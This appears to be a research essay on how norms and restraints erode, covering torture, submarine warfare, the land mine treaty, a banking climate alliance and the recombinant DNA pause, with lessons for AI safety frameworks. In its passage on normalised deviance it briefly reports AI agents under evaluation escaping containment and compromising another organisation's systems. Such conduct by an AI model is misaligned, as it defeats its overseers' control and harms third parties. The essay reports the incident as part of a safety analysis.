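Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that scholars have been too quick to declare norms dead. They re-examine four supposed deaths: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They find that each norm became obsolete or was replaced or modified. They say scholars made the mistake of studying each norm in isolation and measuring its strength by compliance. A norm belongs to a larger structure of related rules, which can support it through long periods of violation.

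Their argument is easier to defend because a norm must "cease to exist in any form" before they count it as dead. A norm that now permits most of what it used to forbid would count as modified, though the people it protected may be little better off than if it had died.

The international evidence mostly suggests that the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread. No state withdrew from the treaties against torture, and the number of parties to the UN convention rose from just over 120 in 2000 to 162 in 2017. Schmidt and Sikkink searched leaked American diplomatic cables and found no government that applauded torture or said the norm was finished. China, Iran and Syria called the United States a hypocrite, a criticism that takes the norm for granted. The Netherlands delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for nearly two and a half years, partly because its leaders feared that prisoners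 taken by Dutch troops might end up at Guantanamo Bay. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Contestation from Within*.

It did damage the norm among America's partners. Forty governments kidnapped suspects, hosted secret prisons or tortured people for the CIA programme. Before 2001 their average record on torture was no different from that of other states, but afterwards it became worse than theirs. The records of the democracies among them did not get worse. Schmidt and Sikkink think officials resisted most where they expected courts or voters to hold them to account. This correlation cannot prove that helping the CIA caused more torture, but some governments did use the American example as an excuse. When an American official complained about secret detentions in The Gambia, the speaker of its parliament compared them with Guantanamo.

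It is hard to tell from compliance whether such a norm is dead or only dormant (no longer controlling conduct but able to do so again), because people break it in both cases. How people talk about the breaches is more informative. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann say that a norm is eroding when violations become widespread and people no longer describe them as violations. Kutz describes a similar sequence, in which officials start to discuss an option they had excluded, then weigh the norm against other goals, then treat it as an obstacle, and finally stop mentioning it.

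If a norm is dormant, we should therefore expect violators to hide what they do or call it something else, and critics to keep calling it a breach. A new leader should be able to revive the norm by appealing to rules that people still recognise. If the norm is dead, we should expect officials to practise the forbidden act openly and without excuses, and anyone who wants the norm back will have to campaign for it from scratch. The American ban on torture looks dormant by these tests. Officials kept the programme secret and denied that it was torture, Obama revived the old rule with an order, and he later said publicly, "We tortured some folks." By 2018 President Donald Trump had not brought torture back, though he had campaigned on it, largely because the military and foreign policy establishment objected. Another attack on the scale of 2001 would be the hardest test of the ban.

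Targeted killing is a useful comparison. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel condemned Israel's targeted killings as "extrajudicial killings", and a poll that August found that 68% of Americans disapproved of them. By 2014 the United States had carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan alone, an architect of the programme had defended it in a public speech, and 66% of American voters approved of drone strikes abroad. The presidential order against assassination remained in force throughout, and officials maintained that drone strikes were not assassination.

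*Normative Transformation, Prohibitions, and International Politics* warns that calling this the death of a norm means taking sides in an unsettled dispute over what counts as assassination. The warning is fair, but whichever side is right, American officials openly practised something very like what they had recently condemned. An AI company could do the same to a safety rule by keeping its wording unchanged while moving the company's most important products outside the definition of what the rule covers.

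### The advantage of defending what exists

Whereas McKeown's revisionists try to overturn an established norm, a norm antipreneur tries to block a new one or defend the existing order against it. Bloomfield (2015) introduced the term in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* because he thought researchers had paid too much attention to people who promote norms and too little to those who resist them. He argues that scholars underestimate the large advantages antipreneurs have when the existing order is entrenched.

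A supermajority rule can protect whichever norm is already in place, as the whaling dispute shows. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its rules. Before 1982 this protected the whaling countries, and environmental groups had to encourage non-whaling countries to join before a moratorium on commercial whaling could pass. Since then the same requirement has protected the moratorium. Its defenders can keep it with slightly more than a quarter of the votes, even if most members come to oppose it.

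The lawyers who attacked the torture ban should have been at a similar disadvantage, because treaties and criminal law prohibited torture. They avoided it for a time by writing their memos in secret. The ban's defenders could not organise against memos they had not seen, and they coordinated much better after the memos leaked.

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to release. A norm of withholding dangerous models needs nearly every frontier developer to comply, so an antipreneur defending this status quo has to win over only one. Once a norm becomes law, the advantage can shift to its supporters. Companies that dislike California's requirement to publish safety frameworks must now persuade legislators to repeal it, or get a court or the federal government to override it.

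### Breaches that become routine

Norms can also erode without anyone setting out to challenge them. In one such process, people repeatedly breach a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the breach as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) retells Vaughan's case, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof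 that it was safe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe and were not knowingly trading lives for a schedule. This makes the weakening of a norm harder to notice than when people weaken it deliberately.

Barkett and colleagues apply four mechanisms from this research to AI companies:

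- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, so people who want caution have to prove their case. Barkett and colleagues see this pressure in the competition between AI developers and between the United States and China.
- False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. A company may rely on its record with earlier models when it releases a more capable one.
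- Structural secrecy arises when the division of labour keeps warnings from those who could act on them. Safety researchers and product teams work separately, and several researchers have resigned saying that their companies put products first.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs when regulators grow too close to an industry. Boeing employees did much of the official safety certification for the 737 MAX, the airliner that crashed twice in 2018 and 2019. AI developers similarly write, run and enforce most of their own tests.

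The analogy is weakest on oversight. Aviation had a strong regulator that became less independent, whereas AI began with almost no outside oversight, and evaluators such as METR gained access to some companies in 2026. Barkett and colleagues also cite an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's systems. The incident shows that the danger is real, but it is poor evidence of normalisation, because normalisation depends on breaches that seem harmless.

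They admit that their contribution is "conceptual rather than empirical", and that the historical cases do not establish that the same process is under way in AI companies. They chose *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how drift leads to disaster but not how often, because organisations that tolerated similar breaches and then corrected them would rarely have attracted such an investigation. AI companies' revisions of their safety frameworks are also ambiguous evidence of drift, since a company might loosen a rule because it has drifted or because it has learned that the rule was badly designed.

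Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalising deviance when they revise their frameworks. If they are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events and the language should grow more permissive. Researchers could check this against the published versions of the frameworks. However, timing alone may not distinguish the two well, because AI companies receive safety findings and news of rival models almost every month, and an analyst could match many revisions to either.

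## How fast have other restraints been reversed?

The American government began to get around its own ban on torture less than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Four other restraints, on submarines, land mines, bank lending and genetic engineering, gave way at very different speeds. Biologists and officials relaxed the rules on genetic engineering as they learned more about the danger, and an AI company that loosens its safety framework would like people to believe it is doing the same. The other three broke down, wholly or partly, under outside pressure.

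### Submarine warfare

Navies had long accepted that a warship should stop and search a merchant ship, and get its crew to safety, before sinking it. Submarines are badly suited to this because they are easy to sink when they surface to give a warning, and they have no room for the people they would have to rescue. Early in 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, and that policy was one of the main reasons the United States entered the First World War in April.

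Governments spent much of the next two decades writing a rule for submarines. A version drafted in Washington in 1922 never took effect, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 did, and a protocol of 1936 opened its rule to every state. The rule barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until the passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany and Japan both accepted the protocol. It provided for no inspectors, so a navy that broke the rule risked only protests, retaliation and perhaps a trial if its side lost.

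Germany was the first to abandon the rule in the Second World War. It loosened its submarines' orders in steps from the autumn of 1939 and declared a zone of unrestricted attack around Britain in August 1940. By then, Britain had ordered its forces to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States was still neutral and officially still held to the rule.

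Since its founding, the United States had defended the freedom of the seas, the right of civilian ships to sail without interference from countries at war. HistoryNet's book review *Execute Against Japan* calls this "a bedrock principle of American foreign policy". On December 7, 1941, less than five hours after Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare," which allowed American submarines to attack merchant ships without warning.

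*Execute Against Japan* (2009) is a history by Holwitt, a US Navy submarine officer. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits him with refuting the common view that the navy turned to unrestricted warfare only because of Pearl Harbor. American officers had been drafting War Plan Orange, their plan for a war with Japan, since 1906. According to a scholarly review of the book, successive drafts treated a long naval war of attrition as increasingly certain. Japan depended on imported oil and other materials, so such a war would mean cutting off its merchant shipping.

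In the months before the attack, the navy argued internally about how to do that. Doughty (2016), in another review of the book, writes that the Naval War College and experienced submariners wanted unrestricted attacks. Admiral Edward Kalbfus, the college's president, recommended them in a March 1941 memorandum. The General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised on naval policy, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report, and it influenced the instructions he later sent to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet.

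The reversal took a few hours counting from Pearl Harbor, but about nine months counting from Kalbfus's memorandum. Many naval leaders already thought the old rule was impractical, and the attack removed the political risk of saying so. Someone following only official American statements in November 1941 would have thought the norm was secure.

According to Holwitt, naval leaders reluctantly chose to wage a kind of war they despised, against fishing trawlers, freighters and tankers with civilian crews. This complicates Kutz's explanation of the torture case, in which military professionals defended a norm and civilian leaders overrode them. Here the professionals overturned the norm themselves, and there appears to be no document showing that President Franklin Roosevelt or other civilian leaders took part in the decision to carry out the policy.

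The order also took effect long before the campaign succeeded. American torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode when they hit, and Holwitt describes submariners making daring attacks that failed. The navy did not correct all the faults until the autumn of 1943. After that, its submarines destroyed much of Japan's merchant fleet.

It is hard to say whether the norm recovered. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol. But it did not base his sentence on those violations, citing the British order about the Skagerrak and American conduct in the Pacific. The tribunal still upheld the rule, which fits Percy and Sandholtz's view that the norm did not die. But no navy has waged a comparable submarine campaign against merchant ships since 1945, so the rule has not been tested as severely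 as it was during the war, when navies broke it.

### The land mine treaty

The ban on anti-personnel mines had much stronger legal support. Finnemore and Sikkink treated its rapid spread in 1997 as a model cascade. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada's foreign minister invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty, which they did fourteen months later. Members must never use, make or keep such mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks, and a campaign group publishes an annual report on how well countries comply.

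The ban also affected some countries outside the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States, which never joined, produced no new land mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint began to weaken after Russia, also outside the treaty, invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines on a large scale. Ukraine, though a member, used mines in its defence, and the United States supplied it with more in 2024.

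No member had left the Mine Ban Treaty before 2025. On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, in a Polish Ministry of National Defence *Statement* (2025) that said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April. Latvia's parliament was the first to vote for withdrawal, in mid-April. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban and is not a neutral judge, calls the parliamentary approvals "rushed" in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

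The treaty requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. The last exit came less than a year after the ministers' recommendation.

A state that leaves must also explain why. Lithuania's notice, *Lithuania* (2025), gives the fullest reasons. Lithuania argued that mines would slow an invading army, deter an attack and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically. It added that membership would not keep mines off its territory, since Russia had mined Ukraine even though Ukraine was a member. Poland complained in its notice, *Poland* (2025), that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint".

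Russia was already outside the treaty when the five states joined between 2003 and 2012. Since then, they have come to see a Russian attack as more likely. Reciprocity seems to matter more here than in the torture case, which it did not explain well. Governments could accept a restraint that Russia rejected as long as they did not expect to fight Russia.

Estonia appears to have abandoned the norm partly out of conformity, which Finnemore and Sikkink list among the motives for adopting one. When the ministers made their recommendation, Estonia's defence minister said that the country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines, but that the region should decide "in solidarity", as Euronews (2025) reported.

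The treaty's exit rule may have led all of them to leave sooner. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters presumably wanted to stop governments from abandoning the ban just when it mattered. But Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, argue that Russia's neighbours saw Ukraine trapped by this rule and left while they still lawfully could. A provision that makes a norm hard to abandon in an emergency can therefore encourage members to abandon it earlier.

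Ukraine, which could not leave, announced that it was suspending the treaty from July 17, 2025. It argued that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. Delval and Rogers think this argument is hard to defend, because the treaty exists to restrict the use of mines in war.

Other members mostly limited their objections to statements. In June 2025, a group of African countries led by South Africa asked the five withdrawing states to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates issued a joint warning. Canada expressed regret but blamed Russia's behaviour. It had hosted the treaty's signing, but by 2025 it was leading the NATO force that defends Latvia. When the members met in Geneva that December, they expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and rejected Ukraine's suspension outright. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said the meeting's text was too weak.

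By late November 2026 the exits had not spread beyond the five. Norway, which also borders Russia, was still a member. The five withdrawals and Lebanon's arrival took the treaty from 166 members to 162, the number given in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty's president said in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines* (2026) that new members had counterbalanced the departures, which is nearly true in numbers. But the other two recent arrivals, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, are unlikely to fight a land war, and losing states that might, such as Poland and Finland, weakens the norm's purpose.

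The practice has so far changed less than the law. Poland and Finland had each destroyed about a million mines or more by 2016, and Latvia had finished destroying its own in 2010, according to *Latvia* (2025). These countries need newly made mines before they can mine a border, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce them. An AI company that drops a safeguard does not have to rebuild anything comparable before its practice can change.

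The greater loss may be the norm's influence on countries outside the mine ban treaty. In December 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits, allowing American forces to deploy mines without geographic restriction. Still, unlike the lawyers who redefined torture, the five governments leaving the treaty did so openly, gave reasons and promised to protect civilians. Even as it left, Poland called the treaty "a vital instrument of disarmament diplomacy", which suggests that it did not think the norm was dead.

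### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with the support of the United Nations but without a treaty. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, meaning that they would finance no more carbon pollution than was removed from the air. At its peak, the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

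Each bank in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance set its own climate targets within common guidelines and reported its progress. No regulator checked whether banks kept their promises, and a bank could leave simply by saying so. Goldman Sachs left in early December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had followed by January 7, 2025.

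Canadian banks left next (ESG Dive, 2025), followed later by several large banks elsewhere. The remaining members tried loosening the rules. In April the alliance released more flexible guidance on climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), and that spring it also dropped a requirement that had applied to all members. Other prominent banks left over the summer. The alliance suspended its work at the end of August while members voted on its future, and it closed on October 3, 2025, ten months after Goldman Sachs left.

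Observers have offered three explanations for the collapse: political pressure, the risk of antitrust lawsuits, and lower profits from green finance or higher profits from oil and gas.

The timing suggests that the banks left for political reasons. Trump had campaigned on expanding oil and gas production, and AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that members began leaving after his election. The six largest American banks all left between his victory and his inauguration. American banks also left before those in other countries, as we would expect if they were responding to a change in American politics.

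The politicians could threaten the banks with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict business. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke this law, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) says that the first major banks left in late 2024 because they feared antitrust lawsuits, and that departures accelerated after Trump took office.

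Antitrust risk could drive members out of an alliance even without the president's support. In 2023, under President Joe Biden, a sister alliance of insurers lost more than half of its members after Republican state attorneys general raised the same concern. But the large American banks stayed in their own alliance at the time. The election probably mattered because it made an antitrust case more likely, though banks already knew about the threat. If so, political pressure and antitrust risk were not really separate causes.

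Changes in profits explain the timing less well. Energy prices rose sharply in 2022, and lending to oil companies became more attractive, yet the big banks remained members for two more years. Membership did not stop them from making those loans. Lower enthusiasm for green finance may have made the alliance less valuable to them and left them little reason to defend it once it became risky, but that does not explain why six competitors left within about a month.

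The banks left in close succession, which resembles Granovetter's model, in which each actor waits to see how many others act. Membership was safest when every bank belonged, because no prosecutor or politician could single one out. After Goldman Sachs left, each remaining American bank was a little more exposed. The same thing happened among asset managers when BlackRock, the largest, left their climate group in January 2025, and the group suspended its activities soon afterwards.

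The alliance has not recovered, although its guidance remains available to any bank that wants it. Its closure did not end every member's policy, and Singapore's three largest banks said they would continue with their own net-zero plans. Counting members may therefore exaggerate the damage, since some of the conduct a voluntary association promoted can continue after it collapses. But a bank that keeps its plan without the alliance has fewer other banks to answer to if it later drops the plan.

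### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this "recombinant DNA" inside bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance could escape from a laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how the same experiments also attracted entrepreneurs, so the field had both safety concerns and commercial hopes from the beginning.

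On July 26, 1974, *Science* published a letter from the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues. They asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed".

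The moratorium was also short. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, had already set up an advisory committee, which first met immediately after the conference. The NIH issued its rules in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

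The NIH guidelines required stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous experiments. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants, which gave them force that the 1974 letter lacked. Some people wanted far stricter limits. On the day the guidelines were issued, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). A ban would have applied to both Harvard and MIT. The city later allowed the work under its own safety ordinance.

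Relaxing the rules was harder than the drafters had expected. The 1976 guidelines contained no clear process for revising them, so proposals to change them could look like attempts to break them. The 1978 version added a revision process. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the advisory committee discussed each proposed change and any public comments in an open session, and the NIH director then decided. At the end of 1978 the committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists.

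In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions it required for some recombinant DNA experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain used in about 80% of such studies. It relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s. By one estimate, the whole episode delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

The rules were relaxed because the feared dangers did not appear. The same reasoning misled NASA's managers about the shuttle's seals before the *Challenger* disaster, but biologists also tested the danger directly. In experiments published in 1979, NIH scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NASA's managers had no comparable test showing that the seals would hold in the cold.

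Most of those who judged the danger were scientists who wanted to do the research, and by 1980 companies hoped to profit from it. The open sessions and outside members made it easier for others to notice if self-interest was driving the changes, but could not rule it out.

The pause was also easier to keep than a pause in AI development would be. It covered two narrow kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and no company was yet selling a product that depended on it. The pause's success is good evidence that competing researchers can wait for one another briefly, but weaker evidence that companies could do so for years.

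### Comparing the cases

| Restraint | Time to form | First to depart | How quickly others followed | Law or checking | Did it recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar submarine rules | 14 years, from a first draft in 1922 to the 1936 protocol | Germany, from 1939 | Britain in 1940; the United States in December 1941, within five hours of Pearl Harbor | Treaty without inspection | Partly; the rule survived but has had no comparable test since 1945 |
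| Land mine ban | 14 months, from Canada's invitation to the signing | Ukraine used mines from 2022; the Baltic states gave notice in June 2025 | Finland and Poland gave notice within eight weeks | Treaty, six months' notice, annual monitoring by campaigners | The five have not returned; 162 members remained in late 2026 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Formed in 2021, grew to nearly 150 banks | Goldman Sachs, December 2024 | Five more large US banks within about a month; closure after ten months | Voluntary targets, no outside enforcement | No, though some banks kept their own plans |
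| Recombinant DNA rules | 23 months, from the 1974 letter to federal guidelines | No known breach of the pause | The NIH relaxed the rules in stages, mainly from 1978 to the early 1980s | Conditions on federal grants, public advisory committee | Not applicable; the NIH relaxed them on purpose |

How long a norm took to form is a poor guide to how quickly it broke down. The submarine rules took the longest to negotiate, and the United States dropped them in an afternoon. Advance preparation and the rules for leaving explain the speed better. American officers had prepared an argument for unrestricted submarine warfare before they needed it. The land mine treaty required members to wait six months before leaving, which gave critics time to object, but no government changed its mind. The banks could leave at once, so other banks had little time to organise a response.

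We chose these four cases because somebody reversed or relaxed a restraint, so they can show how reversals happen and how long they take, but not how often norms are reversed. To estimate that, we would need to list the norms in force at some date, without regard to what happened later, and count how many still held after ten or twenty years. Even in the land mine case, about 97% of the members stayed.

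The selection leaves out restraints that have lasted, and the non-use of nuclear weapons is a clear example. No state has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, all without using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint comes from a norm and how much from fear of retaliation or doubts about the weapons' military value. No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that bans their use outright, so the restraint has lasted 81 years with less support from written law than the submarine rules had in 1941.

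## How far can one prominent person change what others find acceptable?

When Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, other large American banks soon followed. Its departure might have persuaded their executives that the alliance was a bad idea, or it might only have shown them that a respected bank could leave without disgrace. A prominent person or company can change what people believe is right, or what they think others will accept. The second kind of change can happen much faster because nobody has to change their mind about what is right.

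### Hidden opinions

Preference falsification means hiding one's real view under social pressure and expressing a more acceptable one. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Many Iranians had hidden their opposition, so nobody could see how widespread it was.

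In Kuran's model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with the side's popularity. People also dislike saying what they don't believe. Let x be a person's private preference for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of society that the person expects to back it. The person sides with the opposition when

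F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F is the reward for backing the opposition, and f is the reward for backing the government. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. The value of S at which someone switches is that person's threshold in Granovetter's sense, and Kuran's model offers an explanation of where it comes from. The people who most dislike the government switch first, because they give up the most satisfaction by pretending to support it.

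In one of Kuran's examples, everybody publicly supports the government. If people come to expect that less than 20% of society backs the opposition, that expectation fades and everybody continues to support the government. If they expect more than 20%, the government's strongest opponents speak up, which encourages milder opponents to join them, until everyone publicly supports the opposition. In another example, no change in expectations, however large, could start a revolution. An observer who heard only public statements would find unanimous support for the government in both societies and could not tell which was close to revolution.

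Kuran gives some people more weight than others, such as an army lieutenant in the capital over a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. Leaders can expose hidden discontent, change people's private preferences, or make it more rewarding to join them. The first two are the two routes of influence. Rewards are a matter of power, and a president or a large customer can combine them with the other two, which makes it hard to tell what worked. Kuran also thinks that generations of leaders may fail before enough people secretly agree with them.

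The theory is easier to apply after a surprising event than before it. *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) connects it with the French Revolution, the election of Donald Trump and the fall of affirmative action. But Kuran points out that once a regime has fallen, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against it. An AI executive who says a safety rule never made sense, after rivals have dropped it, may be exaggerating in the same way. Better evidence would compare what people do in private with what they do in public before any collapse.

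### What an election result changed

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, made that comparison with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In the 2016 presidential election, Trump won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton won the county that contains the city, so the researchers could truthfully tell half the participants that Trump had won locally and the other half that Clinton had.

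They then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants to reduce immigration. To make the group's position clear, they quoted its founder's view that American society needs a "European-American majority". The donation itself cost participants nothing. They promised half of the participants anonymity. The rest read instructions suggesting that other participants from their area might see their names next to their decisions.

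| What participants learned | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

News of Trump's victory made almost no difference to what people did in private. About a third of the willing donors who had read about Clinton's victory seem to have held back when others might see them, but this reluctance disappeared among those who had read about Trump's. On average, people who had read about Trump's victory also estimated that 50% of local voters would agree with the founder's anti-immigrant statement, compared with 43% in the other group. Participants gave these estimates after the donation, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

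These results alone cannot show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, run in the weeks around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's victory removed one. Before the vote, people who had received no news of Trump's rising popularity were less willing to donate in public than in private, but this gap closed after he won.

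The researchers also studied how people judge someone who breaches a norm. They told 1,830 Democrats about a donor from the Pittsburgh experiment, without naming the city, and asked them to divide $2 between themselves and that donor. Participants gave an average of 78 to 81 cents if the donor had donated in private, or in public in an area Clinton had won. They gave 88 cents if the donor had donated in public in an area Trump had won, and only 8% of them gave nothing, compared with 18% to 22% in the other groups. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that a public donation in a Trump area might be mere conformity, so it is weaker evidence of what the donor believes. The difference in average gifts is small, and one of the three comparisons just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The difference in the share who gave nothing is clear.

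A norm can therefore weaken quickly while private opinion stays the same, because more people breach it openly and others punish them less. But participants in these experiments learned how a large number of voters had behaved, rather than seeing Trump do anything, so the results are better evidence for the influence of an election than for the influence of a speech. In another version, the researchers varied only how popular participants thought anti-Muslim views were, without mentioning Trump, and found a similar pattern. When an AI executive drops a safety rule, there is no comparable vote, so others learn only what one company thinks and must guess how many in the industry agree.

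### What a court ruling changed

The US Supreme Court is somewhat like a single influential actor, since only nine judges decide and their rulings are widely reported. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 ruling that gave same-sex couples throughout the United States the right to marry. Before the ruling, they recruited more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read an article predicting that the court would rule in favour of gay marriage, and others read that it probably would not. Those who read the favourable prediction thought that more of the public supported gay marriage, and their own attitudes also became more favourable.

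Tankard and Paluck then questioned 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real decision. This time, people's estimates of public support rose sharply after the ruling, but their own opinions did not change over about five months. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that the pattern was the same among liberals and conservatives. The estimates may have risen because people trusted the court to know which way public opinion was moving. Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in separate data from different people at each date, so repeated questioning probably did not cause it. But the whole country learned of the ruling at once, so the study had no comparison group.

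The experiment and the survey produced different results on private attitudes. The survey is probably the better guide to what happens outside a laboratory, where people hear a decision criticised as well as announced.

Later research complicates the finding that private opinions stayed the same. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which anti-gay bias declined after states legalised same-sex marriage. Inverse reports that in the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court's ruling, bias had also been declining but rose afterwards. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, could not explain the backlash from the data, but suspected that people saw the federal decision as a threat to their values and that the effect had since faded. *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges* (Turnbull-Dugarte,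 2020) found a backlash even in Israel, among people exposed to news of the ruling.

A national average may hardly move if some people become more favourable and others more hostile. An authority's decision also seems to persuade people less, or even provoke them, when they see it as imposed from outside. A government that tells AI companies to drop a safeguard could therefore make the safeguard's supporters more determined, while convincing everyone else that the norm no longer holds.

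### How much popularity matters

In *Changing climates of conflict*, Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2016) studied people with no official authority. Their study covered 24,191 pupils in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey. Each pupil could name up to ten schoolmates they had recently chosen to spend time with. The researchers called the 10% of pupils named most often "social referents", because these pupils attracted the most attention.

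In a randomly chosen half of the schools, the researchers invited a group of pupils to spend the school year taking a public stand against conflict. These groups totalled 728 pupils, or about 26 per school, according to the archive of the study's data (2020). The pupils picked the conflicts that mattered in their own school and made posters with slogans about them, according to *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, which describes a later programme based on the same method. The researchers drew participants at random from a larger pool, so by chance some groups contained more social referents than others.

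The schools whose groups had the most social referents saw the greatest drop in conflict, which supports the idea that well-connected people have more influence over a norm. The evidence for the programme as a whole is weaker. Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) gave the overall reduction in its title, but a *Correction* (2018) lowered the estimate to 25% and noted that the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers had disciplinary records for only 49 of the schools. Even the strongest effect required a group of pupils to campaign for a year, which is very different from one celebrity changing a norm with a remark.

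*Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) doubts that unusually influential people matter as much as marketers believe. In most of the paper's computer simulations, large cascades depended on having enough easily influenced people. Influential individuals spread ideas much further in a few kinds of network, but Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reports that the researchers thought those networks unlikely to resemble the real world. Frontier AI may be an exception because its few companies all watch one another.

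### When one company counts as three

Granovetter's threshold model can account for some people having more influence than others. In his example, a person will join a riot once half of the crowd has joined, and 48 people out of 100 have done so. If the person knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and counts each friend twice, the rioters seem to make up 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins even though fewer than half of the crowd is rioting.

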